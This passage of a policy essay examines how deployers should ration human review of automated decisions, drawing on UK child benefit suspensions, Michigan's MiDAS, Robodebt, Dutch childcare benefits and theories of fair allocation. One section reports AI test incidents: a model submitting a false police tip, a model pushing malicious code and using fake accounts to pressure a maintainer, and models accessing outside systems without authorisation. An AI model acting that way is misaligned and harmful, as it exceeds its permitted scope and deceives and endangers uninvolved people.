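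A deployer that wants customers who reach a person to get mistakes corrected can let front-line staff reverse common, inexpensive decisions, such as those about refunds of up to $300. For all other decisions, it should record how long customers wait for someone who can reverse them, because customers may reach a person sooner yet wait longer for one with that authority.

The 15-minute limit may also take reviewers away from people who don't call. If a deployer moves five of its 20 reviewers to the phones, it loses 240 ten-minute reviews a day. Those reviews might have gone to frozen wage accounts whose owners couldn't call because they were at work. Hiring more staff avoids this trade-off, and so does letting people request a review through a form at any hour, as Horný recommends.

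Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building transfers to a person into their AI service products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk's pricing makes transfers cheaper for the deployer, but it also means that Zendesk earns more when its AI finishes the conversation, so deployers should check that customers who ask for a person get one.

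### Reviewing every refusal

If a deployer automatically sends every adverse decision to a person, review no longer depends on who asks for it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a system for distributing humanitarian aid that follows this rule. The software can rank households and build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak trained the model on simulated people and compared its scores with data from four household surveys, but neither step shows how the queue would work in a real aid programme.

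The number of reviewers needed to check every refusal depends on how often the agent refuses. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and refuses one in ten, about 21 reviewers could check all the refusals at ten minutes each. Checking every case at the same pace would take more than 200 reviewers.

Suppose the two groups in the earlier example each received 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewing all 20,000 without waiting for appeals, at $10 each, would cost $200,000. If reviewers catch half the errors, they make 1,000 corrections, 500 in each group. Now suppose the deployer reviews only appeals. If 120 wrongly refused people and perhaps 180 others appeal, it spends $3,000 and makes 60 corrections. The extra 940 corrections from automatic review cost about $210 each, so automatic review is worth paying for if a wrong refusal costs people more than that on average. That would justify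 it for frozen wages but not for most refused refunds of $30.

That estimate favors automatic review, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's file lacks whatever the affected person would have added. If the catch rate fell to 30%, each extra correction would cost about $365. The deployer could tell people that a review is already under way and invite them to send evidence. They would get the review even if they stayed silent, and they wouldn't first have to prove their case, as some benefit claimants had to.

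Medicare Advantage shows that human review of refusals isn't enough by itself. Federal rules require a physician or another health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, yet insurers overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed in 2025. These plans made nearly 53 million prior-authorisation decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Having a second reviewer spend ten minutes on each denial would require about 380 more full-time staff across the industry, or about 1,140 if each review took half an hour. Those are modest numbers for plans that cover roughly 36 million people, though the staff would need medical training.

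A deployer can also get around a rule that covers only refusals by having the agent keep asking for more documents, or by leaving people in a queue that never reaches them. Nowak's system would face this problem whenever the aid ran out. The rule needs a time limit after which an undecided request counts as a refusal and goes to a person. Wrongful approvals need a separate check, because the neighbours of a factory with a wrongly granted permit have no refusal to review.

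### When software writes the appeals

AI may change how many people request review more than any law does. KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors appeal denials. A language model can already turn a refusal letter and a few notes into a competent appeal in minutes, in whatever language the insurer uses. This should help most with the obstacles that poorer patients face, if they have the tools and know they can appeal.

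AI tools would also lead more people to appeal refusals that were correct. Writing an appeal used to take an evening, which discouraged people who expected to lose, including many who would have won. When it takes a minute, an appeal is a weaker sign that something went wrong. If everyone appealed, the deployer would have to review every refusal again.

Even a small increase in appeals can overwhelm a busy team. In the queueing model from the section on customer value, about 9% more appeals would take an employee from 90% to 98% busy and raise the average wait from 90 minutes to more than eight hours. If the appeal rate on HealthCare.gov rose from 0.3% to 3%, insurers would receive about 2.5 million appeals a year. At ten minutes each, they would need about 235 full-time reviewers instead of 24.

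Deployers will be tempted to have another AI system reject the weaker appeals, but people would then lose human review at the stage that was supposed to guarantee it. Charging a fee or requiring a phone call would reduce the number of appeals, but would again favour people with money and free time. Filtering out appeals that look machine-written would be worse, because it would block people who used AI to write in a second language.

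Deployers would do better to use software to organise the queue and leave the decisions to people. If people can state on a short form what the agent got wrong and what evidence they have, they do not need to write a polished letter. Software can group appeals about the same fault, so that one reviewer settles the common question and the deployer applies the answer to everyone affected, whether or not they appealed. It can also rank the remaining appeals by the harm at stake. The ranking should not depend on how many messages a person sends, or people who use software to complain every hour will move ahead of those who ask once.

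## Who has ended up with the uncorrected errors

When nobody appeals or reviews a wrong decision, the affected person bears the loss. Few organisations publish enough to show who these people are. One of the best recent accounts comes from UK public auditors, who examined what happened to 23,794 suspended child benefit claims. The suspensions came from matching two sets of government data, not from an AI agent. But like deployers of agents, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, had software that produced more cases than its experienced staff could check.

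### Child benefit and the flight records

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. Some claimants move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to use the passenger details it collects from airlines to identify claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that these records couldn't prove where anyone lived. Airlines send the details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. Someone who flies out and returns by ferry can also appear to still be abroad.

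The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which a random sample of 200,000 claimants produced 4,262 matches. HMRC first removed 79 cases, for instance because the claimant had died. Experienced staff then looked for the others in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, and removed 527 people who still seemed to work in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It concluded that 61% were ineligible.

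HMRC took that figure as support for stopping payments before asking questions. But the figure also meant that 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot were entitled to the money.

### A check too difficult for temporary staff

HMRC had planned to run the full rollout with experienced staff from another benefit, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check requires judgment. For example, a payment from a former employer's pension doesn't show that someone still works in the UK. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff decided that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC kept the simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was working abroad for the government. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed how moving the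 PAYE check would affect claimants.

The Home Office search also began to cover absences over five years instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned the change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born.

HMRC told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making and that its staff made each decision to suspend a payment. But the staff didn't first check the employment records that would have cleared thousands of claimants.

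In August 2025, HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week. In the week of 20 October, it opened 5,240. If a PAYE check takes ten minutes, checking that week's cases would have taken about 22 experienced people working full time, while two could have kept up with the weekly numbers in August. HMRC could therefore have kept the check by continuing at the slower pace. Instead, it opened almost 10,000 enquiries in the fortnight from 13 October, just as claimants' calls and complaints from members of Parliament were revealing the problem. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October.

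HMRC then trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. The table shows the results of both stages as of April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
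| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |
| Suspended but later cleared | 1,411 of 3,656 (39%) | 14,156 of 23,794 (59%) |

The missing check accounts for about three in eight of the mistaken suspensions. The other 8,829 people would probably have lost their payments even if the temporary staff had done the simplified check first, although experienced staff might have cleared some of them.

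The 59% may also be slightly too high. In the autumn, HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it thinks this explains why it found a smaller share ineligible than in the pilot. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had cleared about 14,400 people and found about 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open.

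The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* cites an earlier, higher figure from HMRC, which reported that it had reinstated over 70% of the initial cases by January 2026. This percentage seems to cover only closed cases, since Marks's monthly figures show that HMRC had cleared 13,100 of the 18,100 cases closed by then. Eligible people's cases tended to close first, so the percentage fell as HMRC worked through the rest.

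### What claimants had to prove

Payments stopped before the letter arrived. Claimants had a month to send bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a medical summary and travel documents showing when they had left and returned. Someone who had cancelled a trip was unlikely to have a ticket for the journey home.

People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. HMRC had used a five-page form with 14 questions in the pilot. It hadn't tested the longer form and couldn't tell the auditors how many people received it, though it believes most did.

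At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would hold back about £360. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but backdating doesn't help a family that needs the money for that week's shopping. According to Marks's figures, about 1,600 people waited until 2026 for HMRC to confirm they were eligible. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

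HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. They were about one in 280 of the people it had wrongly suspended. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the small number may reflect low take-up as much as low harm.

HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, and the published totals count them together with people HMRC had good evidence were living abroad. Many of those who didn't reply had probably left the country, but some may have missed the letter or given up on the form. Any eligible family among them is still without its money, which HMRC's accounts would show as a saving. HMRC was certainly wrong about some people, because the number it classed as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as some won reconsideration.

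### What the 14:1 return counted

Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the exercise would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of £14 for every £1 spent. It expected £366 million of the savings to come from using the travel data to identify about 75,000 ineligible claims, and the rest from smaller child benefit checks. The return compares the fraud and error prevented with HMRC's spending, so it leaves out the income that eligible families lost during a suspension and the hours they spent collecting documents.

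Counting those losses would probably not have stopped the exercise. If each mistaken suspension cost a family £500 (an invented figure), 14,400 of them would cost £7.2 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved.

But it could have saved the PAYE check. Checking all 23,794 people at £10 a case would have cost about £238,000 and spared 5,327 of them a suspension. The check was worth doing if a suspension cost a family more than about £45. HMRC also had to answer more than 22,500 calls from claimants, so the check might have paid for itself even if HMRC had counted only its own costs.

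HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 and restored the PAYE check at the start of the process. It now gives claimants at least a month to reply, keeps paying them in the meantime, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. By late July, it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries and found just over half of the people in those closed cases eligible, though the first cases to close may not be typical. The new process still picks out many eligible people, but most of them now only have to do some paperwork and don't lose their income.

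### Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia

HMRC corrected its mistakes quickly compared with the three earlier welfare systems that *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS to find fraud and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS posted questions to claimants' online accounts, which many no longer used, and automatically recorded fraud if a claimant didn't answer within ten days. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus penalties of up to four times their value. Its annual income from penalties, including those imposed in error, rose from $3 million to $69 million.

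MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt scheme both wrongly averaged people's income. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the next six. Averaging gives $500 a week for all twelve weeks, so six truthful reports of no earnings look false. Australian staff had previously reviewed such discrepancies, but under Robodebt the government demanded repayment without that review, and people had to prove they owed nothing.

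In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software to score childcare benefit claims for fraud risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials examined high-risk claims by hand but weren't told why the software had selected them.

| Case | People affected | What staff checked first | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | Over 40,000 accused of fraud | Nothing | Refunds in 2017, settlements from 2024 |
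| Netherlands, from 2013 | Up to 30,000 parents accused of fraud | High-risk claims, without the reason for the score | Government resigned in January 2021, compensation delayed |
| Australia, 2016–2019 | About 526,000 sent debt notices | Nothing | Scheme ended in November 2019, refunds announced in May 2020 |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | 23,794 suspended | Basic facts, but not employment | 93% of eligible people's cases completed by the end of December 2025 |

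The harm was also greater in the earlier cases. Gilman reports bankruptcies and lost homes in Michigan, at least three suicides in Australia, and more than 1,600 Dutch children taken into foster care, though other problems may have contributed in any one family.

Unlike Michigan's agency, HMRC could hear from the people it had harmed. Its staff handled thousands of calls a week at the peak, and the increase in calls helped it recognise the problem. Michigan's agency left over 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Judges were criticising the agency's evidence by 2014, but it carried on for another year. In Australia, the government defended Robodebt for more than two years after its failings were widely known.

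### Errors by income, nationality and place

Nearly all the people harmed in these four cases were receiving benefits, and many of them had little money. These cases show that poorer people bear the errors of welfare systems, but not that an organisation is more likely to make a mistake about a poor person than a rich one. Testing that would require error rates for different groups within the same system. Few sources report them by income, although the US insurance records discussed earlier show that insurers denied preventive care more often to poorer patients.

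The child benefit figures allow one comparison by place, between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland and cleared 744 of them, or 90%, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home, and the Home Office data didn't capture that last leg. HMRC had recorded this gap before the rollout. Among Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to places other than Ireland, HMRC found a rate of ineligibility similar to the rest of the UK's. This is good evidence that the gap in the data caused the extra errors.

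The National Audit Office has recommended analysing how fraud and error vary between groups of claimants. HMRC knew before the rollout that women, ethnic minorities and foreign nationals were over-represented among child benefit claimants. But it has published no error rates for those groups, so nobody outside HMRC can tell whether it wrongly suspended payments to some of them more often than others.

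The Dutch evidence on ethnicity is stronger. According to research that Gilman cites, people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be singled out for fraud. This ratio alone doesn't show how many of them were innocent, but the government couldn't produce evidence of intentional wrongdoing in 94% of cases, so most of the extra suspicion probably fell on people who hadn't committed fraud.

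The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for people who can't wait about five weeks for their first regular one. The department's fairness analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected for investigation. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department withheld which groups did worse, saying the details could help fraudsters, and it hadn't yet tested for disparities by race or sex.

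The department said the disparities raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person makes the final decision. That defence depends on how many of the model's mistakes the staff catch. Even if they catch them all, innocent people who asked for an advance because they needed money quickly still have to wait for the investigation to finish.

Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets in which people challenged algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The errors arose when agencies turned legal rules into software using flawed data or poor design, or when the software couldn't do what the rule required. Gules-Guctas concludes that these failures are systemic and that agencies can't deal with them just by fixing problems afterwards.

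Court records are good for tracing how an error happened, because the parties have to produce documents and explain them. But like appeal figures, they can't show how common errors are or who suffers most of them.

*Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists harms that a refund wouldn't repair, including ruined credit, loss of independence and preventable death. It recommends that agencies first determine whether a benefits decision is suitable for an algorithm.

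### When an agent harms an outsider

A benefit claimant at least has a file and usually a right to appeal, but AI agents can also harm people who have no relationship with the deployer. The best-documented recent cases come from tests by AI developers and a government institute, not from commercial use.

On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page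 contained no description.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If it had got through, detectives might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby. That person would have had no reason to suspect that an AI company was involved and no way to ask it for a review.

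Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some involving US government websites, and says they had "minimal real-world impact". The company notified the agencies concerned and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its description of the impact seems fair for the tip, but that was because of the police's spam filter, not human review at Anthropic.

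A more serious case occurred the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anyone who later installed the software could have been at risk.

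The project didn't accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the maintainer, who had no part in the test, had become the last human reviewer of someone else's agent. AISI didn't have to pay the maintainer for that work or warn them about it beforehand. The maintainer also faced what seemed to be pressure from several people. A deployer's own reviewer would at least have known that the request came from an agent.

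Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. Across several models, AISI found such actions in ten of 122 runs of the same exercise, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both rates come from hacking with safeguards off, so they can't be used to estimate how often a customer-service agent harms outsiders.

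AISI's security team noticed suspicious network traffic on 28 July, and the institute published a report a week later. Other incidents took much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, a testing partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. That search missed a set of records, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

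Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these, and Claude examined them for signs of similar incidents. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken one person more than 750 working years. The search found no other incidents as serious, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and its model for that finding.

### How much human review would have prevented

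The four welfare cases are well documented because they went badly wrong. Systems that make few errors don't usually lead to a public inquiry, so these cases can't show how often automated decisions fail. They also leave out failures that never came to light, such as small losses and wrongful approvals.

The lack of human review also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Michigan offers the most direct comparison, because people took part in some of its fraud findings and not in others. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), Robert Charette reports that the state later found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had been involved.

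If the two sets of cases were alike, human involvement roughly halved the error rate. The same reduction in the automated cases would have spared about 16,000 people a false accusation, but about 18,000 would still have faced one. The cases may have differed, however, because Michigan didn't choose at random which ones a person would handle. The people involved also worked with the same faulty records and under the same pressure to find fraud.

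In Australia, reviewers with enough time and authority could have asked for payslips before the government demanded money. If they had checked only whether the software had averaged the income correctly, they would have approved the same false debts. The main fault was the averaging method, which the courts found unlawful, and correcting it once would have been better than correcting it in half a million separate reviews.

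The Dutch case shows most clearly why we shouldn't assume that people will correct a machine. Software helped choose whom to investigate, but people and the law caused much of the harm. Officials investigated whole groups of parents on suspicion, and strict rules allowed them to reclaim a full year's benefit over a small mistake. A parliamentary inquiry criticised a basic attitude of mistrust towards parents.

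People can also make unfair decisions without software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names common among white Americans received about 50% more replies than equally qualified applicants with names common among Black Americans. Adding human reviewers can therefore reduce a machine's errors and still leave some groups worse off, if the reviewers believe some claimants more readily than others.

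The UK case is the strongest argument for giving reviewers the right evidence before a decision takes effect. HMRC's temporary staff did little good until they looked at employment records, and then they restored 5,327 payments. The same check before the suspensions would have spared those families the loss of income.

HMRC came close to measuring what human review prevents. At the end of October 2025, it opened about 370 enquiries with the employment check first, a shorter letter and no immediate suspension. But it made all three changes at once and doesn't seem to have chosen the cases at random, so a lower error rate wouldn't have shown which change was responsible. A deployer that wants to measure the effect of human review could give it to a random half of similar cases before the decisions take effect, then audit both halves.

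## What fairness requires when review is rationed

The families whose child benefit HMRC stopped could fairly ask why nobody had looked at their employment records first. When a deployer has too few reviewers to check every case, the shortage explains why some people miss out, but the deployer still needs to tell them why their cases weren't chosen for review.

The answer depends partly on what a review is for. People lose nothing when a more accurate machine makes the final decision if a review only corrects errors, but if it is also a hearing, they lose someone who has to listen to them and reply.

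### Correcting errors and hearing people out

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) recounts her case and argues that even cases like hers don't justify a general right to have a person decide.

Huq's first reason is accuracy. Where people and machines can do the same task, such as predicting who will reoffend, machines often make fewer errors, and people who can override them tend to introduce more errors. In several studies, probation officers who adjusted a risk score made its predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentencing differences between judges almost doubled in some places. Huq also doubts that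 a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official who takes a dislike to someone can humiliate them in ways an impersonal system doesn't.

Taylor had information that the machine lacked, which seems a better reason for human review. But Huq replies that a right to appeal won't select people like Taylor. Wealth, education and class probably predict who appeals, and some people with bad claims will win. Effort spent on individual cases can also delay repairs to the system that keeps producing them. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the aim as better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

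Job seekers seem to value human review for more than correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices each between pairs of invented hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal to a person. An appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. This effect hardly changed as the error rate rose, though it should have grown if people valued appeals only for correcting errors. A human decision-maker added 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

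These results fit the idea that people want a hearing for its own sake, but they don't prove it. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found more support for the error-correcting view. Its American participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, mainly because they expected people to be more accurate and thorough. Beliefs about whether the judge would understand the litigant or let them speak explained less of the gap, which narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing. These participants rated someone else's case, while the job seekers imagined their own, which may account for some of the difference in results.

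A deployer shouldn't treat such ratings as proof that its procedure is fair. The job seekers only slightly preferred having AI advise and a person decide over having AI screen applicants first, although only the former lets a person see the applicants whom the AI would reject. Wang and colleagues also cite research from 1990 in which a chance to speak made a decision seem fairer to people even when they spoke too late to change it. A company could exploit that by hiring sympathetic staff who have no power to correct mistakes.

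### What remains if the machine is more accurate

As shown earlier, reviewers who check a very accurate agent's decisions at random can add more errors than they fix, but reviewing appeals can fix more than it adds. Suppose 100 people appeal with evidence the agent never saw, and the agent was wrong about 20 of them. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 5% of correct decisions would fix 12 errors and add four. Greater accuracy weakens the case for checking every decision, but there is still good reason to review appeals from people who have new information.

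A bank that wrongly freezes $1,500 of wages should release the money once it knows of the error, even if its agent makes fewer mistakes than any clerk. Huq argues that an error alone doesn't show that anyone was wronged, since even criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. That is a reasonable point about how accurate a system has to be, but it doesn't settle what a deployer owes someone after an error is found. Huq was also writing about governments, not companies that hold their customers' money.

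Other scholars want to keep a role for the individual. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for a right to contest decisions in addition to regulating whole systems. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) objects that accuracy comparisons leave out the emotional and moral side of deciding about people. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) agrees with Huq that the European right has failed, whether its purpose was accuracy or dignity, but proposes replacing it with other ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions.

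Someone in the organisation has to answer for a decision, even when an agent can respond to objections politely and correctly, because only people with authority over the rule can defend it, change it or make an exception that it doesn't provide for. A deployer therefore owes a correction to anyone who shows that it made a mistake, and a reply from someone with authority to anyone who objects, though this doesn't require a person to read every file. The deployer shouldn't ration these corrections or replies, but it can ration its search for errors that nobody has reported, and principles of distribution apply to that search.

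### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

The bank in the earlier example can review 200 of its 800 daily cases. There are 200 cases of each type: business fees (A), data requests (B), frozen wage accounts (C) and wealthy customers' card disputes (D). The table shows how five principles would divide the reviews.

| Principle | Where the 200 reviews go | Customers' losses prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
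| Greatest total benefit, in dollars | All to D | $10,000 |
| Priority to the worse off | All to C | $7,500 |
| Enough for everyone, then greatest benefit in dollars | 120 to C, 80 to D | $8,500 |
| Claims in proportion to the chance of error | About 29 each to A and B, 71 each to C and D | $6,350 |
| Equal claims | 50 to each type | $4,550 |

A utilitarian wants the greatest total benefit, so who gets reviewed first depends on how the bank measures benefit. D comes first if the bank counts dollars, but C comes first if it counts well-being, because the same loss hurts a poorer customer more, which the welfare weights reflect.

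Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) describes the priority view, which goes further. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, even after allowing for how much more a dollar does for a poor person. If a review would do two people the same amount of good, the worse-off person should get it. Parfit compares being badly off to living at high altitude, where people struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. The priority view therefore gives no reason to make everyone equal by reviewing nobody. The bank would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off, because the view doesn't set an amount.

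Harry Frankfurt argues in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether everyone has enough. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an allocation rule that gives a resource to people who would otherwise fall below a minimum. In the table, suppose an error would leave 120 of the C customers unable to pay for food or rent. Those customers get the first reviews. The rule doesn't settle who gets the other 80 reviews, so the bank needs a second rule for those. The first rule also treats someone just above the minimum very differently from someone just below it.

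In John Broome's *Fairness* (1990), a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but wasteful. A lottery is the next best option because it at least gives them equal chances. Broome thinks a large enough benefit can justify an unfair choice.

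The odds of review that the bank should give each case depend largely on what its customers have a claim to. If they have a claim to human review, all 800 claims are equal and each case should have a one-in-four chance. If they have a claim to a correct decision, people at greater risk of an error have a stronger claim to review. C and D cases have a 5% chance of error and A and B cases have 2%, so a C or D case should be two and a half times as likely to get a review as an A or B case. Critics of Broome doubt that anyone can measure claims precisely enough to set such odds. A bank can at least estimate error rates, though it will find it harder to compare the harm of a leaked address with that of a frozen account.

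Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that different goods should go to people for different reasons, which depend on what each good means in a society. Money shouldn't buy a vote or a verdict, even though it can buy ordinary goods such as boats. One of his examples is the American Civil War draft, which let a man buy his way out for $300. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a modern version, in which the well-off get human lawyers and a select few get human review of their posts, while everyone else gets automated versions.

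A correction is more like a verdict than something people buy, like a boat, because it establishes what the deployer owes. Walzer's approach helps less when people disagree about what a good means. Some would call a dispute over a $30 refund a matter of customer service, but hardly anyone would say that about a frozen wage account.

### How hospitals and other institutions ration

Institutions rarely allocate scarce goods and burdens by one principle. Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) examines how they make these allocations, from transplants to military service. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on Elster to distinguish three criteria based on people's welfare. Homelessness services often put the person in greatest need first, some selective schools take the pupils who will end up doing best, and battlefield medics treat those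 who will gain most from treatment. Institutions also use waiting time, status, influence and lotteries.

Ranking cases by the value of a review gives priority to the people who would gain most from one. Ranking them by who will end up best off would make no sense, because it would favour customers who were comfortable to begin with. But prioritising the greatest gain has a drawback too. Das notes that transplant programmes commonly put sicker patients first even when treating healthier ones earlier might save more life overall, partly because people find it harmful to feel that society could abandon them. Customers whose type of case never reaches a reviewer might also feel that they could be abandoned.

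Rules that are fair within each institution can together produce an unfair result. A courier's case might fall just below the cut-off for human review at the phone company, the bank and the insurer, and none of them would know about the other two. If each also gave every case a 5% chance of review, the courier would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one review.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles for allocating treatments such as organs and vaccines, and find none sufficient alone. They don't consider ability to pay a plausible principle for life-saving treatment. They distinguish principles that ignore something important from those that take account of something irrelevant. A lottery ignores how much each patient would gain, but it is quick and hard to corrupt, so it can be part of a larger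 system. First come, first served favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel quickly and don't have to worry about work or childcare, even though it seems neutral. A telephone queue for human review has the same fault.

Persad and colleagues also reject always treating the sickest first. If the shortage is permanent, patients whose illness is progressing have to wait until they become emergencies themselves. A deployer that always reviews the case with the nearest deadline would likewise make a customer whose rent is due next week wait until the case became urgent.

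Judging people's worth to society is riskier still. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that chose patients for dialysis favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues accept a narrower kind of usefulness, such as vaccinating the workers who make a vaccine, because other people's lives depend on them. By the same reasoning, a bank could quickly review a hospital's frozen payroll account because nurses' wages depend on it, not because of the fees the hospital pays the bank.

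### Where the medical comparison fails

A deployer's own agent makes the errors that its reviewers look for, whereas a hospital usually hasn't caused the kidney failure it treats. The deployer can therefore give priority to the worse off when deciding whose case to review first, but it still owes a correction to everyone else its agent has wronged.

The deployer also profits from the speed that creates the shortage. Suppose the bank's agent saves $9 a case compared with staff, or $7,200 a day. Reviewing every C and D case at $10 each would cost $4,000. The bank could pay for that and still save money, although customers may have a fair claim to some of the savings as lower fees.

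Most deployers can hire more reviewers, whereas hospitals can't simply get more kidneys. The bank has to choose between the frozen wage accounts and the wealthy customers' disputes only because it stopped at 200 reviews a day instead of 400. Leaving out A and B cases would be much easier to justify, because each review would cost $10 and prevent $3 or less of customers' losses.

Doctors allocating organs also know who is ill, while a deployer doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong. Review is therefore partly like screening, in which most of the people examined turn out to be healthy. The comparison with medicine works best when the shortage of reviewers is short-lived. If a faulty update triples the number of frozen accounts overnight, the bank can't train new reviewers by morning, and it has to triage like an emergency department. If it is still triaging a year later, the shortage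 is its own choice, because it has had time to train more reviewers.

### People who never agreed to the agent

A bank's customers risk being harmed by its agent's mistakes, but they get something in return, such as faster service or lower fees, and they may be able to switch banks. A stranger whom the agent wrongly reports as a debtor gets no benefit and may not know that the agent exists.

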